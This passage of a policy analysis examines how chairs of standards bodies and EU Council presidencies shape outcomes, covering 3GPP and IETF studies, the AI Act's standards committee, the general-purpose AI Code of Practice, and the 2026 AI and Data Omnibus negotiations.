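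Approved requests are an imperfect measure, partly because many correct small errors. In a post arguing against such counts, Qualcomm (2022) pointed out that 3GPP groups often merely "note" a document and still adopt the idea in it. Qualcomm has an interest in how people measure leadership in mobile technology, but its point also applies to measuring a chair's influence, because the counts would miss a chair who helped an idea along without formally accepting a document.

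The most public argument about chairs concerns China. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key posts at 3GPP and at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. He thought they might be able to get standards adopted that favoured their companies. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, described a further fear that Chinese delegates vote as a bloc for whatever their government prefers.

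The counts give some support to the first half of this argument. According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, Chinese organisations held 20 chair and vice-chair posts at 3GPP in October 2021, ahead of the United States with 12 and South Korea with 7. But China also had the most members, 185 out of 764. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) found that Chinese people's share of the chairs at 3GPP, the IETF and the wi-fi committee was well below their share of attendance. Huawei, like other large companies, had more chairs than its attendance would suggest. The figures in the table above point the same way, but they are based on where people live, so a Huawei engineer in Munich counts as European.

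There is no sign that holding chairmanships has helped Chinese firms get their proposals accepted. Schott and Schaefer (2023), in *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization*, found that 3GPP was significantly less likely to accept contributions from Chinese newcomers than from established organisations in industrialised countries. Experience mattered a great deal, whatever the contributor's country. If chairmanships quickly led to success, one would expect better results. However, the study tested origin, experience and collaboration, not chairmanships, and Chinese firms might have done even worse without them.

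**Conflict and delay.** Simcoe tested whether committees work more slowly when more money depends on their decisions. His sample contains 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became a business. For each group he calculated the share of e-mail domains on its mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared standards with informational and experimental papers, which go through the same procedure. Firms fight over standards because they carry the IETF's endorsement, but have little reason to hold up the other papers, which do not.

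Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree a standard, relative to the other papers. Company participation grew by about 30 points in the 1990s, so a typical standard took about eight months longer. Other versions of the analysis give between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, or roughly five months to a year in total.

The comparison cancels out much of the chair's influence by design, because Simcoe assumed that a slow chair delays both kinds of document equally and subtracted one delay from the other. If a chair deliberately stalled a disputed standard, that delay would still be in the 7.8 days, but mixed with everyone else's stalling. He recorded whether a draft's authors had chaired a working group, but only as a control. His results show that commercial conflict slows committees down, which gives a chair more disputes to rule on, but they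 do not show which way chairs rule.

Existing records allow a better test. For each 3GPP group, one could compare how often it accepts a firm's proposals before, during and after a term in which the firm's employee is chair. Comparing groups that a firm chairs with groups that it doesn't would not be enough, because firms probably seek the chair where they are already strong. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, assembled a database of 3GPP's proposals and their outcomes, and Baron and Kanevskaia have the names of the chairs. None of the studies described here combines the two. Only two of the earlier quantitative studies of standards bodies that Baron, Gupta and Roberts listed had data on chairs, both for the IETF.

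### The committee behind the AI Act's standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Files reported that in May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. More than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries have contributed.

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs the committee, JTC 21. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025), his slides for a May 2025 workshop in Poland, he introduced himself as both its chair and Chief Trust Officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems for clients. The conference organiser Informa Connect still listed him with both posts for an event in September 2026. This is a clear case of dual affiliation, because a testing company has an interest in how much testing the standards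 require. There is no public evidence that he has favoured his employer, and his openness about the second job makes it easier for others to watch for favouritism.

The committee's standards were due by August 2025, a year before the Act's main duties on high-risk systems were to apply. By the spring of 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt them only in 2026, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. The timetable then slipped again. In slides from May 2025, Hallensleben (2025) expected most drafts to go out for public comment from the third quarter of that year. By November, Hallensleben (2025) expected this to happen between November and February, and the committee to work through the comments in the second quarter of 2026.

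In between, the standards bodies changed the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards decided in mid-October that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties give their views. If the enquiry went well, a standard could skip the formal vote that normally follows, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The boards called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

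This gives the small group much more proposal power than an ordinary drafting team. Normally, members can ask for changes at the enquiry and vote on the result. If their comments can only affect the next version, they face something close to the single offer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, under time pressure. In the seven-member example, a chair at 90 got 80 instead of 60 when members could not amend the proposal. The real process is less closed, because the working groups comment first and Hallensleben's November timetable still included time for comments from the enquiry.

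People in the committee disagreed about the effect of the procedural exceptions and extra staff. Hallensleben's slides presented them as a way to gain more time for building consensus. According to the law firm CMS, several members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Both views may be right, because the shortcut saves months at the end but leaves fewer people to settle the wording at the start.

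The first harmonised standard under the AI Act came a year later. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems, in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. By then the AI Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. The committee's delay therefore helped to change the law, although the committee has no power over its text.

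None of this shows that the chair shaped the standards. The Commission's influence on their content is easier to see. The Commission chose the ten subjects, and in February 2025 its AI Office reviewed with the committee what was still missing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks a standard's substance against the Act before citing it. The technical boards, not the chair, decided on the faster procedure. Hallensleben chaired the committee from before the procedure changed until at least the month before the first citation, so nobody can compare drafts written under different chairs.

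Outsiders also can't see much of the process. The IETF and 3GPP publish enough of their records for Simcoe and Leiponen to count who proposed what, but most of JTC 21's working papers are not public. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC, and on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

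### The code for general-purpose models

The Code of Practice is the closest thing in AI regulation to a text written by its chairs. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In September 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. Most came from universities and research institutes. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risks, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical measures against them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on how companies should govern them.

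About 1,000 people and organisations took part. They commented on each draft in writing and in meetings, and the model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The chairs decided what to change, without a vote, and published three drafts. They presented the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the first meeting and ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

None of these chairs worked for a firm that would have to follow the rules, which removes the usual conflict of interest. But they had views of their own. Bengio, for example, had warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. If chairs shape texts, their influence should show on subjects like this one.

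The drafts differ most clearly in the list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
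| March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| July 2025 | The same four as in March 2025 |

Every version of the code includes loss of control. The preamble to the AI Act already mentions the risk of humans losing control over a model, as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so the chairs could hardly have left it out. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence of Bengio's influence. Automated AI research, meaning models that speed up the development of other models, was no longer listed separately after the first draft.

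Discrimination is the more telling case because the Act's preamble mentions it too, so the law allowed the chairs to keep it or drop it. They kept it in a narrower form in December, then in March moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. In the final text, discrimination is not one of the four risks that companies must always assess, though they must also go through a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil society groups protested the change.

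There are at least two explanations for why the chairs dropped discrimination from the list. They may have responded to pressure from developers, who had said they wanted a shorter list and lighter duties. Or they may have read the Act strictly, since it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate on a large scale. The order of events fits both explanations. Participants' comments on each draft might have helped distinguish them, but the AI Office did not publish those comments.

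The chairs probably had more influence on outside evaluation. For the most capable models, the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A code that let companies do all the testing themselves would have satisfied those words. Under the first draft, independent experts would instead assess a model before and after its release. The chairs chose this starting point themselves, and every later version kept some form of outside evaluation, although large developers publicly attacked the drafts.

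The requirement for outside testing survived with exceptions. Under the final text, a company must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or the company searched for evaluators in good time and found none. The first exception can cover many updates of existing models. The second reflects a real shortage, because few organisations can test for dangerous capabilities, but it also gives companies less reason to help the supply grow. One would expect developers to win exceptions like these in a negotiation, but the chairs may also have seen for themselves that the stricter version could not work.

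The developers had influence because they could refuse to sign. A Council presidency needs a certain number of votes, and the chairs of the code needed signatures. Suppose the seven members are companies, and each signs if it prefers the code to 0. A code at 20 would get all seven signatures. A code at 60 would lose the companies at 10 and 25, and one at 90 would also lose the company at 40. Refusals can't block the code, however many there are, so the chairs have to decide how many signatures they would give up for a stricter text. Meta refused to sign the actual code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the other large American developers signed the whole code.

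The Commission's influence is easier to document. It appointed the chairs, organised the process and set the timetable. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the day the duties took effect, it could write binding rules itself. This gave companies a reason to accept a code written by independent experts, since the Commission's version might have been worse for them. The Commission also had to judge whether the code was adequate, and approved it at the beginning of August.

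The Commission's influence continued after the chairs had finished. One commitment in the code, which the chairs wrote in 2025, covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Companies must divide the work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret that commitment. The study concentrates on the division of roles because it needed the most clarification, and it adds a detailed checklist. Companies that want to know what the commitment requires of them may now look first to that checklist.

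## The EU AI Act under successive presidencies

The code of practice adds detail to rules in the AI Act, which passed through seven presidencies between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Council's final vote in May 2024. Cyprus chaired the Council's work on amending the Act in 2026. If chairs shape content, drafts should change at handovers in ways that suit the new chair. The rules on general-purpose AI and the ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people both changed enough to check this.

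### General-purpose AI, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal contained no rules on general-purpose AI. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, and a system that can translate, answer questions and write code has no single purpose. The gap matters when, for example, a firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of another company's model. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the law has to specify whether the firm or the model's developer must document the system and check its data.

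Successive chairs gave different answers.

| Chair | Date of text | Who had duties |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | November 2021 | Only whoever put a general-purpose system to a use that the Act regulated |
| France | May 2022 | Also the developer, if others might use the system for high-risk purposes |
| Czechia | December 2022 | The same developers, but only after the Commission had adapted the requirements to them |
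| Spain | December 2023 | Developers of all general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

The sharpest change came when France took over from Slovenia. According to Agence Europe, governments discussed France's partial compromise in the Council's telecommunications working party on 17 May 2022. The compromise introduced a new definition of general-purpose systems, which covered open-source software and tasks such as image and speech recognition. Developers whose systems might be put to a high-risk use would now themselves have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems.

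This reversal looks like the work of France, a new chair from a new trio, but France could also have produced it by simply writing down other governments' reactions to Slovenia's text. Slovenia circulated that text only a month before its term ended, so most of the reactions would have reached France.

Czechia, the next in France's presidency trio, still applied the requirements to general-purpose systems, but less strictly. Under the position that ministers agreed on 6 December 2022, the Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act came into force to specify how the requirements applied to these systems. A developer could also avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

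OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, on 30 November, too late to affect the Council's position, which the ambassadors had approved on 18 November. ChatGPT therefore had no influence on France's widening of the rules, but it greatly influenced the later changes. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its name for models that can serve many purposes. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, document their models and, if the models generated content, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

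Spain led the Council's side of the trilogues from July 2023, with a mandate that Czechia had brokered before ChatGPT was released. The deal it reached in December was much closer to the Parliament's approach than to that mandate. It imposed duties on models regardless of how people later used them, including a requirement to summarise training data. Most of the change made during Spain's presidency came from outside the Council.

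It also went against the wishes of France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states. In November 2023, they circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish basic information about each model and face no penalties at first. The three had about 47% of the EU's population, but blocking a text takes at least four countries. President Macron criticised the December deal within days. On 2 February 2024, under Belgium's presidency, the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously.

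The three governments did win some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, a year after their duties began. Any chair who needed the votes of three large countries would probably have made similar concessions.

### Why France changed sides

France widened the AI Act's rules while it held the presidency, but resisted binding rules 18 months later as an ordinary member. The sceptics can explain this by arguing that France may have wanted light rules all along, but as chair had to write a text the majority would accept. On that reading, holding the presidency reduced France's influence over the text.

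France's interests may also have changed. In 2022 the main developers of general-purpose systems were American and many French firms were their customers, so putting duties on developers would have suited those French firms. In April 2023, former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral AI in Paris, and France had a developer of its own to protect. Cédric O, the digital minister for most of the French presidency, became an adviser to the company and argued for lighter rules. The political mood in Germany changed in a similar way, with Aleph Alpha as the domestic developer it hoped would succeed.

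France's position may have changed less than it seems, because the rules under discussion had changed. The 2022 text covered systems that might be put to high-risk uses, while the proposals of late 2023 covered powerful models regardless of use, so a government could support the first and oppose the second. This explains only part of the shift. The joint paper's main argument was that risk lies in how people apply a technology, yet France's own 2022 text had placed duties on developers before anyone had chosen an application.

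The founding of Mistral is probably the best explanation for France's change of position, because the timing fits and there is no public sign that France disliked its own text in 2022. But if the text suited France at the time, the episode is no longer evidence that a chair sets aside its own preferences, since France could equally have written what it wanted and later wanted something else. France's written comments from just before and just after its presidency would help settle this. If France pressed Czechia to loosen the rules in the autumn of 2022, before Mistral existed, the sceptics' reading would look much stronger.

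### A ban that the chair left out

The ban on sexual images is easier to trace because it went from a request to a clause within a few weeks under a single chair.

Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated large numbers of nude images of real women and of children. In January Spain proposed banning such tools through the AI Omnibus, which the Council had just begun to negotiate under Cyprus's presidency. The Commission had designed that bill to postpone and simplify parts of the Act, largely because the technical standards were late. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries backing a ban by 4 February, though legal constraints might limit what governments could add to the bill.

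Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* reported that the two countries included their wording in their comments on Cyprus's first draft. The Council compiled those comments on 11 February. Cyprus's second draft, dated the following day, contained no ban.

Twenty-one governments then commented in writing on the second draft, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records some of their views on the omission. Spain repeated its proposal and marked it "Red line". Ireland supported a ban if it was carefully drafted, and Slovenia supported one if it did not duplicate existing law. Belgium shared the aim but did not want it to delay the bill, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' opinion. Finland opposed any new prohibitions because they would push adoption closer to August.

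Spain and France wanted bans with the same name but different scope. The Spanish ban covered any system with the aim "or the effect" of generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if this was likely to cause significant harm. The French ban covered systems "designed to" produce sexual content without consent or images of child abuse. The French wording might have missed Grok, the product that had caused the scandal, because its owner could have argued that a general chatbot was not designed to produce such content.

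Cyprus's third draft, of 5 March, still had no ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes made with AI. Isalia Stieffatre of Agence Europe noted that Cyprus did not appear to have accepted the request for one, despite a heated debate (*EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*). Five days later, the final draft of the negotiating mandate included the ban. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban* reported that Germany and Slovakia had joined France and Spain in backing it. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the four had threatened to block the whole bill without it.

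The chair's text changed once the ban's supporters had the votes to block the bill, which suggests that their threat to do so was decisive. Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia, the four backers named in early February, had only about 28% of the EU's population, too little to block under the Council's voting rules. Spain, France, Germany and Slovakia had about 46%. Slovakia was needed because blocking takes at least four members, and France, Germany and Italy had lacked a fourth in 2023.

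Cyprus was also under other pressure in the same direction. The Record reported that members of the European Parliament backed a similar ban on 11 March, so the Council would have faced the demand in the trilogue anyway. The Next Web emphasizes a letter in which the Commission acknowledged that existing EU law did not ban such systems, but it dates the letter to 11 March, the day after Cyprus added the clause, so the letter can't have prompted the change.

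It isn't clear why Cyprus held out for three drafts. It may have been waiting for the lawyers, or it may have shared Finland's worry about time. Nothing public suggests that it opposed the ban itself. Cyprus delayed the clause by about a month, but on 13 March the ambassadors approved a mandate that included it.

### Other corrections to the draft

Governments also changed the Commission's bill on smaller points, and Cyprus mostly accepted these changes. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register AI systems that fall within a high-risk area but that the provider considers harmless. Most governments wanted to keep a simpler version of the duty, and only France explicitly wanted to abolish it, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Cyprus's second draft kept registration but reduced the information that providers had to supply.

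Neither side was satisfied. Italy objected that the authorities would no longer see why a provider thought its system harmless, and would struggle to decide which cases to check. France asked to restore the Commission's version. Sweden went further and wanted to drop even the duty to document the assessment. The March mandate kept registration, which was roughly the position most governments held.

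The Commission had proposed that the rules on high-risk systems start once it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or on a final date if they never were. Several governments disliked letting the Commission decide when the rules would start. Denmark praised Cyprus's second draft for having "definitive deadlines", and Ireland also preferred fixed dates. The mandate set the start dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

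In these cases, the chair wrote down what most members wanted. This doesn't show that Cyprus lacked influence. As chair, it did not file comments as other members did, so its own wishes are unknown, and a chair that agreed with the majority would have produced the same drafts.

### The deadline of 2 August

Under the original Act, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Unless the Omnibus became law by then, the duties would apply while most of the standards that firms needed were unfinished, and many national authorities would have to enforce rules they weren't ready for. The Council and the Parliament had both accepted the new dates by March, so failure to pass the Omnibus in time would hurt both.

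Unlike an ordinary bill, this one could not wait for the next presidency. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that on 25 February the ambassadors made clear that they wanted a swift agreement because of the deadline. After the first trilogue on 26 March, officials settled most of the text in three weeks. Five issues remained: the wording of the ban, the treatment of products, the powers of the AI Office, the deadline for marking AI-generated content, and the deadline for national "sandboxes", in which firms can test AI under supervision.

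The hardest issue was how the Act should apply to products covered by EU product-safety laws, which it lists in two groups. For products in Section A, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the product law. For those in Section B, the requirements apply only later, through changes to the product law itself. The Parliament wanted to move everything in Section A to Section B, arguing that manufacturers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules. Cyprus told the ambassadors that this had no support in the Council, because whole sectors would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

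The same paper nevertheless offered the ambassadors a range of concessions. The smallest was a package of clarifications that kept Section A intact, and the largest was Option D, which would move "some sectoral laws, for example the Machinery Regulation". On 22 April, almost all the ambassadors opposed moving any of these laws, but they gave Cyprus room to reduce duplication in other ways.

Cyprus used that room for manoeuvre to prepare a package of six concessions for the second trilogue, on 28 April. Reuters reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) that the talks failed after 12 hours. The Parliament criticised the Council for being unwilling to compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026).

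The ambassadors did not attend the trilogue and received the chair's account of it two days later. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) calls the package "very generous", says the Parliament had briefly seemed on the verge of accepting it, and asks the ambassadors how much further they would go. Vaznonytė saw this reporting role as the advantage presidencies have in trilogues. The Commission could have contradicted the account, but it had no evident reason to object to a deal on its own bill.

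The new paper offered another graduated set of options. Options B and C added deadlines and extra duties for the Commission, which would have to decide where the AI Act should give way to product law. Option D would now only move the Machinery Regulation.

The third trilogue began on 6 May and ended in a deal early the next morning. Makers of machinery no longer have to follow the AI Act directly. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery law. The deal kept the existing arrangement for other products but added a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where a product law already contains similar requirements. Both sides also compromised on the dates.

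| Issue | Council mandate, March 2026 | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for existing systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |
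| Product laws moved out of Section A | None | All | Machinery only |

The new start dates were never in dispute, but disagreement over the rest of the bill held them up for weeks. Nothing in a trilogue is final until everything is agreed, so neither side could secure the postponement while the question of products was open, as Conventus Law pointed out. A short separate law on the dates would have removed the pressure, but also the leverage of everyone who wanted something else from the bill, including the Parliament on machinery and the four governments on the ban.

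The same negotiations produced a ban wider than the French version. Providers may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them without significant technical changes unless they have reasonable safeguards against this. This second rule covers general chatbots, as Spain had wanted, but unlike the Spanish text, it exempts providers with such safeguards. Using any system to make the images is also illegal. The negotiators dropped an exclusion for conduct that criminal law already covers because the Parliament had raised concerns about it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

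### What Cyprus gained and lost

The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, the Parliament voted for it on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, the day before Cyprus's term ended. In the Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called it "a testament to the Cyprus presidency's commitment". Cyprus got the credit for finishing the law but had to share credit for its most popular clause with Spain, whose government headlined its statement *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026).

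It is harder to find anything Cyprus gained in the text. The ban came from Spain and France, the fixed dates had wide support among the governments, and the exemption for machinery came from the Parliament. The Council gave up two months on marking AI content and four on sandboxes, but all 27 governments shared these losses, and no public document suggests that Cyprus minded more than the others.

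Option D is the most likely example of influence by the chair. Cyprus chose which options to offer, and it named machinery. It could have named medical devices instead, and the exemption might then have gone to a different industry. The Commission had already proposed, in a separate bill, to move the medical device laws to Section B, and Finland had supported this in its February comments. But machinery was a natural choice, because Germany had asked in February for lighter duties on machinery makers and its consent was valuable. The Parliament may also have cared most about machinery. Cyprus has no large machinery industry to protect, so if the choice was the chair's, the benefit went to other countries.

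The deadline strengthened Cyprus's position with the governments, which could not safely wait for a better offer. It weakened Cyprus's position with the Parliament, because a presidency that wanted to finish by 30 June was unlikely to walk away. The Parliament rejected the offer of 28 April and won a concession on machinery nine days later. Ireland had supported both the ban and fixed dates in February, so those parts of the law would probably have been the same under either chair. The main risk was that, without a deal, Ireland would have taken over with about a month left before 2 August and the law might have arrived too late.

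## One clause on AI training data under two presidencies

Cyprus finished the AI Omnibus in time but had to leave the Data Omnibus to Ireland. One clause of that bill, on whether companies may train AI on personal data without asking people, took a different form under each chair. Because the bill and the voting rules stayed the same, comparing the two versions is about as close as AI legislation comes to a before-and-after test of what a chair changes.

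### What the clause would do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets an organisation use such data only on one of six grounds. The best known is consent, but AI companies care more about "legitimate interest", which does not require people's agreement. A company can rely on it if its purpose is legitimate, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own interests. Those people can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

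AI developers often train their models on this basis already, though lawyers have disagreed about whether this is legal, as Cornelißen explains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted the practice in principle in 2024. It said the outcome would depend on the facts of each case, such as where the data came from and whether people knew it was online.

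The Commission wanted to settle the matter in the GDPR. Under its proposed Article 88c, when a company needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system, "such processing may be pursued for legitimate interests". The article made exceptions where another law requires consent, and where people's interests or rights outweigh the company's, especially if those people are children. Developers would also have to limit the data they use, stop models from disclosing retained personal data, tell people more about what they do, and give them an "unconditional right to object", which is stronger than the ordinary right.

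People disagree about how much this would change. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argued in *AI* (2026) that the version the Council later approved would make almost any use of data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The wording of the Commission's version did not go that far, because a regulator could still find that people's rights outweighed the company's interest, though the company could support its case with a law that named AI.

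### Article or recital

The Council argued mostly about where in the law this rule should go. EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the law, followed by articles, which contain the rules. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a comment on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recitals can influence how people interpret a law but, unlike articles, are not binding. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but nobody can use one to avoid complying with an article.

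Suppose two firms in different countries train models on the same forum posts. If the law mentions AI only in a recital, each national regulator applies the general test and treats the recital as guidance, so one might allow the training and the other forbid it. If an article covers AI training, both regulators must accept that it can rest on legitimate interest, and they can differ only about the exceptions.

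Industry groups also argued in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, that a recital would not give businesses the certainty they need. The gap may be smaller in practice, since regulators already accept the principle. Cyprus also pointed out that the GDPR names direct marketing and network security as legitimate interests only in its recitals.

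### From article to recital and back

| Draft | Chair | Where the AI rule stood |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | None (Commission proposal) | Article 88c |
| February 2026 | Cyprus | Article 88c |
| April 2026 | Cyprus | Article removed |
| May 2026 | Cyprus | Recital 33a |
| June 2026 | Cyprus | Recital 33a, with wording from Germany |
| September 2026 | Ireland | An article again |
| October 2026 (mandate) | Ireland | Article 88bis |

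Article 88c was removed in April, two months earlier than The Brussels Times reported. Cyprus's first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), still contained the article's wording. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed Cyprus's removal of several provisions from the Commission's bill, including a narrower definition of personal data, but did not list Article 88c among them.

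Cyprus removed the article in its second draft, dated 15 April. In a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it argued that the article would add nothing because data protection authorities had already accepted that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. The article would also single out one technology in a law meant to apply equally to all technologies, and one legal ground in a list where none ranks above the others. Developers might also struggle to honour an unconditional right to object once they had trained a model. Cyprus added that "several delegations", which it did not name, had asked for the removal.

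The argument about technology is not entirely convincing, because the same draft kept another article written only for AI, which excuses developers when sensitive data ends up in their training sets unintentionally. Cyprus presumably based the draft at least as much on what governments would accept as on principle. Agence Europe reported the draft under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, which was wrong because companies could still rely on the existing law and the Council reversed itself within five months.

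By May, Cyprus had added recital 33a, which stated that using personal data to develop an AI system "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller" (whoever decides how to use the data). In June, Cyprus added a sentence on the interests of artists and wording that Germany had suggested. France thought the sentence on artists did not belong in a law on personal data, and Czechia could not see what it required.

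Ireland's draft of 3 September returned the rule to the articles, and noyb published a leaked copy along with *KI* (2026), a fierce attack on it. The mandate the governments agreed on 21 October contains the rule as Article 88bis.

### Why Cyprus ran out of time

Cyprus had hoped to finish the mandate itself. It sent the ambassadors a draft dated 21 June for their meeting on 26 June. The Austrian parliament's register lists this draft as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The ambassadors had not agreed a mandate when Ireland took over five days after the meeting.

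The AI clause was only one of the obstacles. Fourteen governments sent written comments after a meeting on 15 June, and staff at the Council of the EU compiled them as *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026). Germany wrote that it "cannot accept the text" and warned that Chancellor Merz might complain at that week's summit about the Council's lack of ambition. Besides the return of Article 88c, it wanted a narrower definition of personal data, an impact assessment of the rules on cookies and more freedom in how countries collect reports of cyber incidents. Spain had a fundamental objection to the rules on those reports.

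Cyprus also lost support with a change meant to gain it. The ambassadors had asked on 8 June for more protection of trade secrets, but after Cyprus provided it, Czechia said it preferred the earlier text, as did the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece.

Several governments wanted more time. Cyprus circulated its note on the last full draft on 11 June, four days before the meeting. Poland asked for more technical discussion of the GDPR, and Germany agreed with others that more time might be necessary. They could wait because this bill, unlike the AI Omnibus, had no legal deadline. Governments that wanted Article 88c had another reason to wait if they expected Ireland to be more sympathetic than Cyprus, but nothing in their comments suggests they reasoned this way.

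### Who moved the clause?

Critics see Ireland's own interests behind the change. According to noyb, most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The Irish data protection authority therefore leads the supervision of many of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, doubted that Ireland could be neutral, and a group of academics asked the Irish government to step aside from the file. Schrems told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

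The Brussels Times reported that Google hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, where policymakers and diplomats drank with people from the industry while protesters outside held up signs reading "Shame on Ireland". The reception shows that Google wanted good relations with the chair, but not who wanted the article, which Ireland had put back around four weeks earlier.

Mark Scott, who writes about digital policy, and Barry Colfer, a political researcher, think governments were already moving towards lighter rules. On their account, Ireland wrote down where the majority was heading, as the Council's neutrality norm requires of a chair. If they are right, the article would probably have come back under any chair.

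Two pieces of evidence from June that seem to support Scott and Colfer have little bearing on the clause. On 10 June, Germany circulated a paper asking for easier use of data in AI training. The paper concerned the Data Act, a separate law on who can use the data that connected products generate, and sought an exemption for *non-personal* data. Cyprus rejected the proposal as too late and too far-reaching.

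The other is the ambassadors' guidance of 8 June, which Cyprus described three days later in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Some ambassadors had complained that the draft did too little to simplify the law. In response, Cyprus changed the provisions on trade secrets and incident reports, dropped a plan to let people refuse cookies through their browser, and gave companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. But it left out Article 88c and repeated its reasons, although the Council was clearly moving towards business in June.

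### What governments wanted in June

The written comments are better evidence, because governments addressed the clause directly. Denmark's view comes from an earlier round of comments, due 2 June, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The other governments' views come from the comments after the 15 June meeting.

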